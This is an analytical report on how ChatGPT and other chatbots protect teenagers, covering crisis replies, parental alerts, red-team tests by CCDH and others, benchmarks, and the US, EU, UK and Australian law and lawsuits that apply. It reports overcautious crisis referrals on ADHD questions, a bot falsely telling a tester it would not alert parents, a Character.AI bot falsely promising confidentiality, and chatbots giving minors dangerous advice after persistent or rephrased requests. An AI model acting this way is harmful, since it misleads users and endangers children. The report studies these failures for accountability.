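The institute set the 95% threshold itself, with advice from clinicians, and a reply can be useful without a phone number. The expert reviewers found much of the content clinically sound and some of it better than before the launch. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources when they weren't needed, in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD. A teenager who keeps seeing hotline numbers in replies to questions about concentration may stop reading them, and then miss one when they need it.

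The replies also became about half as long but harder to read. On matched prompts, they rose from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level, although the accounts belonged to supposed 13-year-olds. Before the launch, nearly every ChatGPT reply to a crisis prompt contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but only 13% did afterwards.

OpenAI may have cut follow-up questions to make the chatbot less absorbing, which would fit its new rules on dependence. If so, the change removed the useful questions, but ChatGPT still ended many crisis replies by inviting the teenager to keep talking.

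### Parental notifications

OpenAI sends a parental notification to a linked parent by email, text message or push notification when it flags a teenager's conversation as high-risk. According to *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026), software looks for signs that the teenager may come to harm. A few specially trained staff review what it flags and choose whether to alert the parent, who does not receive the conversation itself.

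The alerts cover suicide, self-harm, violence and, since September 2026, eating disorders. They do not cover sexual or romantic conversations, so a parent whose 13-year-old spends every night in a sexual roleplay would get no alert even if the system worked perfectly.

To find out what sets off an alert, the institute opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account and had testers pose as teenagers in four crises. The testers were explicit about the crisis from the first few exchanges, and the conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour, but no parent account received anything. On one account, ChatGPT told the tester that it would not contact their parents, although notifications were on.

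The institute got four alerts on accounts it was using for its main tests. Before the launch, one account received two alerts over several weeks. The first came three hours after the first serious disclosure, and the second after three days. Psychiatrists had judged that 541 of that account's messages warranted a crisis resource. After the launch, another account received two alerts, each within an hour, and 251 of its messages warranted a crisis resource by the psychiatrists' judgment.

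Those numbers don't give a detection rate, because no parent wants 541 emails. But OpenAI never repeated an alert, even though the conversations continued. None of the later emails gave the time of the chat that prompted it, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was from last night or last week. The institute found that some mental health apps made for teenagers did much better, phoning a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

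The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious any one message is. Its own dates cast some doubt on this. It places the first alert after the launch on 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began, so the account had only a few days of history unless testers had been using it earlier.

### OpenAI's reply and the three-hour delay

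OpenAI told the Associated Press that the findings were inaccurate because the bulk of the institute's testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". When OpenAI reviewed a draft of the assessment, it told the institute that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent. It later added this to its help page.

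The institute checked its new accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its interpretation. Fowler (2026), a member of the institute's team, added in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the testers had also seen failures well after the first three hours.

OpenAI's objection can apply only to the alerts, because the roleplay refusals and crisis referrals do not depend on a parent's link, and the institute collected those results over weeks. OpenAI was wrong if "the bulk of their testing" means most of the 4,000 prompts.

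The objection is partly valid for the alerts. An account linked for only an hour could not have produced an alert even if OpenAI's software recognised the crisis, so testing it cannot show whether the software did. The institute's result would be easier to judge if it had excluded those accounts and reported how many remained. It could also have waited a day before testing, but OpenAI's help page had given it no reason to.

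The delay is no excuse if the safeguards are judged by the protection a parent gets. A parent who links the accounts at eight in the evening, worried about that night, would have no protection until about eleven. Before OpenAI changed its help page, parents had no way of knowing this.

Neither OpenAI's reply nor the institute's note gives a reason for the delay. A wrong setting may have held back alerts that OpenAI's engineers meant to start immediately. A design choice seems more likely, because a company that discovered a wrong setting would normally correct it rather than describe it on a help page. The engineers may have decided that new links should take effect in batches, or known about the delay and accepted it.

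OpenAI made a separate mistake by not telling parents when alerts would begin. It could easily have done so in a message when the accounts were linked. It made a similar mistake with the eating disorder alerts, which it announced on 18 August but did not switch on until 10 September. The institute found no message telling parents when these alerts had become active.

### The same alerts after a day's wait

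A second test, a few weeks later, happened to avoid the linking problem. It was run by the Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH), which had counted Grok's sexualised images in January and changed its name from the Center for Countering Digital Hate during 2026. CCDH set up four ChatGPT accounts for simulated 13-year-olds, one each in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Ireland, linked each to a parent's account and left them unused for at least a day. From 13 to 16 October, its researchers asked every account the same 30 questions about eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm.

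In the United Kingdom and Ireland, each parent account received its first alert within 15 minutes after the researchers began asking about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parent accounts received no alerts in at least five days of checking.

| Accounts | Time since linking | Alerts to parents |
|---|---|---|
| Institute, more than a dozen new accounts | Some under three hours, some longer | None |
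| Institute, one account before the launch | Weeks, by the end of testing | Two, after three hours and three days |
| Institute, one account after the launch | Weeks, by the end of testing | Two, each within an hour |
| CCDH, United Kingdom and Ireland | At least a day | Three, the first on each account within 15 minutes |
| CCDH, United States and Canada | At least a day | None |

Neither the institute's explanation nor OpenAI's accounts for all the results in the table. The institute thought that alerts needed a long history of sensitive chats, but the British and Irish accounts had no such history. OpenAI cited the linking delay, but the American and Canadian accounts had been linked for a day or more. Perhaps the system works differently in different countries, or a human reviewer saw the flagged American and Canadian chats and decided not to contact anyone.

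The alert system may also be unreliable. If only six of the institute's new accounts had been linked for long enough, the lack of alerts from all six would rule out only alert rates above roughly 40% (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few attempts). In CCDH's test, two of four parents received alerts, which is compatible with almost any rate between 7% and 93%. A system that alerted about one parent in three would fit both results, and parents could not depend on it.

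According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), CCDH said ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. That is fair if each conversation counts as a case, but half the parents were notified at least once. None of them received an alert about eating disorders, although that subject was on OpenAI's list by then.

### What persistence did to ChatGPT's answers

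CCDH mainly tested what ChatGPT would tell a 13-year-old. Its researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. They then kept trying for up to 20 minutes in each of the 71 conversations where the first answer had been safe. Another 49 produced a harmful answer, bringing the total to 98 of 120 (82%). OpenAI paused the Irish teenager's account partway through, and CCDH counted the attempts it couldn't finish as safe.

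So ChatGPT's safeguards failed in 69% of the conversations in which they had worked at first. The two percentages show how long the safeguards lasted against someone who kept asking about dangerous subjects. Brinsa points out that neither shows how often an ordinary teenager gets a bad answer.

OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings, but objected that CCDH doesn't apply the method consistently across AI products. Inconsistency would matter in a ranking of chatbots, but this test covered only ChatGPT, and its answers would be no safer for a 13-year-old if a rival did just as badly.

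The institute's very different result on similar subjects is a better reason for caution. It found that ChatGPT for Teens generally did not provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food, and that its failures were in referring teenagers to help. CCDH chose difficult questions, used only the free version, and counted an answer as harmful even when it included a hotline number. The institute designed most of its prompts to test whether ChatGPT would notice a crisis. Both results can be right, but the 41% is the share of replies to 30 particular questions that CCDH judged harmful, not a general failure rate.

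It is also hard to say whether ChatGPT has improved since CCDH first tested it. In August 2025, before OpenAI introduced parental controls, CCDH classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. The 2026 test covered a tenth as many first answers and used accounts with different settings.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, written about the 2025 test, calls the failure "not a random bug" and blames a deliberate decision to make chatbots sound human and agreeable. That decision would be a policy choice in the sense used here. It plausibly explains replies that encourage attachment, but it explains less well why a chatbot gives a child dangerous facts, since a cold, formal chatbot could do that too.

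None of CCDH's questions was about sex, so its 82% can't be applied to sexual roleplay. OpenAI may well have trained ChatGPT to refuse such roleplay more firmly. But in 2025 Gemini complied when Lila Shroff rephrased requests it had refused, and the institute's clean result would be much stronger evidence if its testers had spent 20 minutes trying to get past each refusal, as CCDH's did.

### Other chatbots and child-safety benchmarks

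The teenage safeguards of OpenAI's rivals have been tested in less detail in 2026. A mid-2026 list on Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* page rated Grok an unacceptable risk, ChatGPT 5 a high risk and Anthropic's Claude a moderate risk. An earlier version of the list rated the version of Gemini for children under 13 a high risk. The institute has since rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk too, but it expanded its tests between the two ratings, so ChatGPT did not necessarily get worse. Despite the shared rating, ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay throughout the institute's test, while Grok had published sexualised images of children.

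Meta AI did badly in another CCDH test, in which researchers posed as teenagers planning violence. Eight of ten chatbots helped them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, which singled out Meta AI and the search chatbot Perplexity. Meta replied that it had taken steps to fix the problems, and Google and OpenAI pointed to newer, safer models. CCDH still argued that the result proved effective safeguards exist. The test did not cover sexual content, so it does not show whether Meta AI now refuses the romantic conversations that Meta's rules once allowed.

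Researchers have also begun to build benchmarks, fixed sets of tests that anyone can use to compare models. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* presents KORA, a benchmark that covers 25 categories of risk to children. The 32 models, from nine companies, failed nearly half the scenarios on average.

KORA's average covers 25 categories, so a model might refuse all sexual content and still fail half the scenarios because it handles other risks badly. KORA also scores models on their own, whereas a teenager on ChatGPT uses a model with extra instructions and filters. Its results may be closer to what a toymaker buys, since OpenAI's protections for minors' accounts don't come with the model.

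The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), a Canadian study, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude both as consumer products and as models sold to developers, and Meta AI only as a consumer product. It used 420 multi-step attacks in English and French. The share that produced harmful content ranged from under 2% on the most resistant developer system to about two-thirds on the most permissive consumer product. The range is so wide that an average across AI chatbots would be of little use to a parent.

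The audit tested six of the seven categories of harm in a Canadian bill, C-34. The researchers left out the seventh, child sexual exploitation material, because of its legal status. Outside testers can count how often a chatbot refuses to act as a 13-year-old's boyfriend, but the public has to rely on the companies' own tests for sexualised images of children.

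## What the law asks, and whether "it was a bug" is a defence

A company whose chatbot fails a safety test has not necessarily broken the law. American regulators and courts look at whether the company deceived consumers about safety, knew that the user was a minor, took reasonable measures, or sold a defective product. An accidental fault excuses the company under only some of these standards.

The ChatGPT failure of April 2025, which OpenAI blamed on a bug, can illustrate all four. The testers were adults posing as minors, and no court appears to have ruled on the episode, so what follows is not a legal finding.

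### Deceiving consumers about safety

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Most states have similar laws, and New Mexico's was the basis of the jury verdict against Meta.

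OpenAI told TechCrunch (2025) that its policies did not allow such replies to users under 18. A parent who relied on that policy could argue that ChatGPT was less safe than OpenAI had led them to believe. OpenAI could answer that a policy is not a guarantee, and that its Model Spec warned that the models did not yet fully follow the rules. But few parents will have read the Model Spec.

A real bug would help OpenAI's defence somewhat, because a company can't disclose a fault it hasn't found. But that excuse only holds until staff learn about the fault. A company that keeps advertising its protections for teenagers after that is misleading parents, whatever caused the failure.

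The misleading statement can also come from the chatbot. In tests by the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay between the two of them (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). But the company discloses that it trains its models on users' conversations.

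### Knowing that a user is a minor

Some laws apply only if the company actually knows a user's age. The federal children's privacy law requires a service to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13, but a general-audience service has this duty only if it knows the child's age. Other laws also cover a company that should have known. A Florida statute on sexual displays over the internet applies to anyone who "knows or should know or has reason to believe" that the viewer is under 16.

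Knowledge that the users were minors would be easy to prove in the ChatGPT case, because the accounts had ages from 13 to 17 on record. A bug that stopped the age from reaching the model might explain the replies, but OpenAI's records would still have listed the user as a minor.

A child who claims to be 19 is a much harder case. If a law applies only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor, companies have a reason not to check ages closely. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, due to apply from January 2027, partly removes that incentive. Makers of operating systems will have to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device and pass an age range to apps that request it. The law then treats a developer that receives the age range as knowing it.

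A company's knowledge of the danger can also matter. In a lawsuit over Character.AI, the plaintiff accused Google of helping the company distribute a defective product, a claim that required actual knowledge of the defect. The court let the claim go ahead, partly because Google's internal reports had allegedly described dangers in the underlying technology. Staff warnings like those at Meta could help show such knowledge in other cases.

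### Taking reasonable measures

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone it had a duty to protect is harmed as a result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A company should take a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose testing minors' accounts before a release costs $20,000 and would reliably catch a failure that has a 5% chance of happening and would cause $2 million of harm. The expected loss is $100,000, so skipping the test is unreasonable. If the chance were only 0.5%, the expected loss would be $10,000 and the company could reasonably skip it. These numbers are invented, and courts seldom do the arithmetic, but they do weigh the cost of a precaution against the likelihood and severity of the harm it would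 prevent.

The bug explanation is most useful as a defence here. If OpenAI had tested minors' accounts thoroughly and still missed an obscure coding error, it could argue that it had been careful. The known facts don't fit that argument very well, because a few blunt requests were enough to expose the failure.

### Selling a defective product

Negligence depends on how the company behaved, while product liability depends mainly on the condition of what it sold. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which has influenced many state courts, separates manufacturing defects from design defects.

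A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised". If one car in 10,000 leaves the factory with a cracked brake hose, the maker is liable for the resulting injuries, however good its inspections were.

A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is unreasonably dangerous without that alternative. If a car model's design puts the fuel tank too close to the rear bumper, the design is at fault even though every car was built as planned. The injured person usually has to show that a safer design was feasible, and the maker can reply that it would have cost too much or made the car worse.

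Some states, including California, also allow a claim that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, who sued after their teenage son's suicide, make that claim about ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

OpenAI's April 2025 statement comes close to describing a manufacturing defect, because it described a departure from an intended design, which was set out in the company's rules on erotica. If a court accepted the comparison, OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that it had taken care, and an injured minor would not have to show that a safer design existed.

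Calling the failure a bug can therefore protect a company's reputation but weaken its position in court. If the company instead said that its chatbot had behaved as designed and that no practical design was safer, it would get terrible press, but the injured person would have to prove that a safer design was feasible.

American courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it, so OpenAI's explanation that a bug was the cause could count against it. The explanation would not be conclusive, since OpenAI could show that its spokesperson had used "bug" loosely. Courts don't let a plaintiff use a later repair as proof of a defect, so OpenAI's fix could not be used that way.

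A court might also reject the comparison with a cracked brake hose. A manufacturing defect normally affects one bad unit among many good ones. All users of a chatbot may share the same model, though, and an error in its code is present every time it runs, so it looks more like a design defect. The comparison works better if a filter ran on most minors' accounts but was left off on some, because those accounts would be the bad units.

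| Cause of the failure | Closest kind of defect | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | Manufacturing, though a court could call it design | The software departs from its plan, but every copy may do so |
| Misconfiguration | Manufacturing, especially if only some accounts have it | The affected accounts lack a safeguard that the others have |
| Training failure | Probably design | Every user gets the same learned behaviour |
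| Rule error | Design | The chatbot follows a plan that was wrong |
| Policy choice | Design | The company chose the riskier plan |

A plaintiff also has to prove harm. Product liability mostly compensates for physical injury and damaged property, which is partly why the leading chatbot cases are about suicides. TechCrunch's adult testers had no injury to sue over, and a 13-year-old who was upset by an explicit story might not have one that qualifies.

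### Whether a chatbot is a product

American courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. They have also generally refused to apply product liability to ideas and words, so a reader hurt by following a book's bad advice has usually been unable to sue the publisher for a defective product.

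In the leading chatbot case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to Jones, the complaint alleged that a chatbot had drawn Sewell into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

On 21 May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of the claims proceed. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, explain that the court treated the app as a product where the defect came from its design rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. The court relied partly on an earlier Florida case about a Lyft driver who hit someone, allegedly because the company's app was distracting. That claim concerned how the app worked, not its content.

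Garcia's complaint made allegations about both content and design. The content allegations concerned what the characters said about sex and suicide. The design allegations were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

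A lawyer could use that distinction in a case like the ChatGPT one. The same reply could support a complaint about words, that ChatGPT produced erotica, or a complaint about design, that it did not adjust for the age on the account.

The court ruled only that Garcia's allegations, which it had to assume were true, were enough for the case to continue. It declined "at this stage" to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. In July 2025 it refused to certify an early appeal, National Law Review reports. The case later settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no higher court reviewed the ruling.

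AI companies still dispute that product liability law applies to chatbots. In May 2026 Google argued in another suicide case that chatbots' changing outputs make them unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In a case about a mass shooting, OpenAI told a Florida court that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

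In a related California trial, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features that harmed young users, but the court had already declined to extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. California may also produce the next important ruling on chatbots. An order in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped lawsuits against OpenAI from several parts of the state, including *Raine*, to be handled together. There are twelve of them, according to National Law Review.

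### The European Union's answer

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly defines software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run on a company's servers. American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. The April 2025 failure would therefore fall under the old directive, from 1985, which did not mention software.

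European law does not separate manufacturing defects from design defects. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the people the product is meant for, so a chatbot offered to 13-year-olds would have to be safe enough for them. The injured person does not have to prove negligence, and compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm.

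Blaming a bug could be even riskier in Europe. A court must presume that a product is defective if the injured person shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, although the company can try to rebut this. A company that has publicly announced a bug has conceded much of that. It is also responsible for faults introduced by later updates under its control. Courts can order it to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. Injured users could use such an order to obtain logs that outside testers never see.

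### What current rules require for minors

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. That definition may well include ChatGPT. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must disclose that it is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

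SB 243's rule on sexual content is narrow. An explicit story contains no image and doesn't necessarily tell the reader to do anything, so much of what ChatGPT wrote for the test accounts in 2025 might have been lawful under the rule. California's newer law, SB 1119, adds duties from July 2027. Washington (HB 2225) and Oregon (SB 1546) also passed companion chatbot laws in 2026, both due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

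The federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Two bills would go further. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks, and the AI LEAD Act would define AI systems as products, which would settle the dispute that *Garcia* left open. Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026.

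The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which undress people in photos, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It targets the kind of images Grok produced, not erotic text.

Britain's Online Safety Act has required services within its scope to keep children away from pornography since July 2025. But the Act's definition of pornography for this duty excludes text-only content. Many one-to-one chatbots also fall outside the Act because they are neither search engines nor places where users share content. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would not cover an erotic story sent to a 14-year-old, because the story would usually be legal.

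Australia's rules address conversations more directly. Since 9 March 2026, industry codes registered by its eSafety Commissioner have required companies whose companion chatbots can have sexually explicit conversations to keep minors out of those conversations, by checking ages if necessary. Companies that don't comply risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Would it cover explicit text on a 13-year-old's account? |
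|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force | Only if the text directly told the minor to engage in sexual conduct |
| Washington's and Oregon's laws | Due in force on 1 January 2027 | Probably, for companion chatbots |
| US Take It Down Act | In force | No, it covers images |
| EU ban on nudification apps | In force | Probably not |
| UK Online Safety Act | In force | No, if it is only text |
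| Australian codes | In force | Yes, for companion chatbots |

### What regulators have done

The FTC began in September 2025 by ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. It used a power meant for studies, so it was not accusing any of the companies of breaking the law.

In 2026 the FTC opened an investigation that could lead to penalties. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that it began in the summer and concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices by AI companies. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* linked the subpoenas to safety incidents. It isn't clear whether the investigation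 covers sexual content for minors.

The states have moved faster. According to the Morristown Minute, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 technology companies in December 2025 about chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or had sexually explicit conversations with minors, and asked for a reply by 16 January. In the letter, which the Connecticut Attorney General published, they accused companies of using residents, "especially children, as guinea pigs".

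Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker on 8 January 2026, before the deadline. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* also names the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. According to Mondaq's *Kentucky AG Moves to Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats*, the complaint alleges that the platform exposed children to sexual content, that its age checks and filters were ineffective, and that the company misled parents and collected children's data without valid consent.

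Kentucky can make its case without identifying a bug. Its complaint relies mainly on consumer protection and privacy law, which lets the state avoid much of the argument about whether a chatbot is a product. By May, Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) was describing a shift from inquiries to enforcement. Oregon and eight other states sued OpenAI in the autumn.

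### Character.AI before and after its bankruptcy

Families brought the first major claims against Character.AI. Other lawsuits followed Garcia's, including three filed in September 2025 by families in Colorado and New York who blamed the company for children's suicide, a suicide attempt or exposure to sexual content, according to Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC17 News reported. The terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finish the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Jones places the final settlement and dismissal in October. The families avoided a long trial, but the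 public lost the chance to see evidence about how the safeguards had failed.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, with more than $50 million in debt. It blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company, and claimants must seek payment from whatever the company has left. States can usually continue cases that enforce their consumer and safety laws, but they can't simply collect the penalties. Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms could generally run the same chatbots without paying for harm they caused under the old owner.

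There may be little money to share. In early December Disney won a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets for $20 million, and a company called Smirks and Pangs won the platform. Character.AI valued the second bid at more than $32 million, including non-cash items, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash portion at $24.7 million. The two bids would bring in about $45 million in cash, which is less than the debts even before legal costs. Shazeer, De Freitas and Google are not part of the bankruptcy, which makes them more attractive to sue.

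The attorneys general tried to attach conditions to the sale. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that two days after the filing, a coalition told the court that any sale had to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". Three weeks later, the company's standard contract for bidders included none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). On 20 November the states formally objected and asked the judge to exclude sensitive data and the models trained on it.

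Under the winning bid, Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts or associated data of users under 18. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, with completion expected around the end of the month.

However, the AI models are part of the sale and may have been trained on minors' conversations. Jones argues that deleting the chats would not prove that a model no longer contained traces of them. The states pointed to earlier cases in which the FTC went further. In 2022, for example, it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built with data from children under 13. A similar order here could take away much of what the buyer is paying for.
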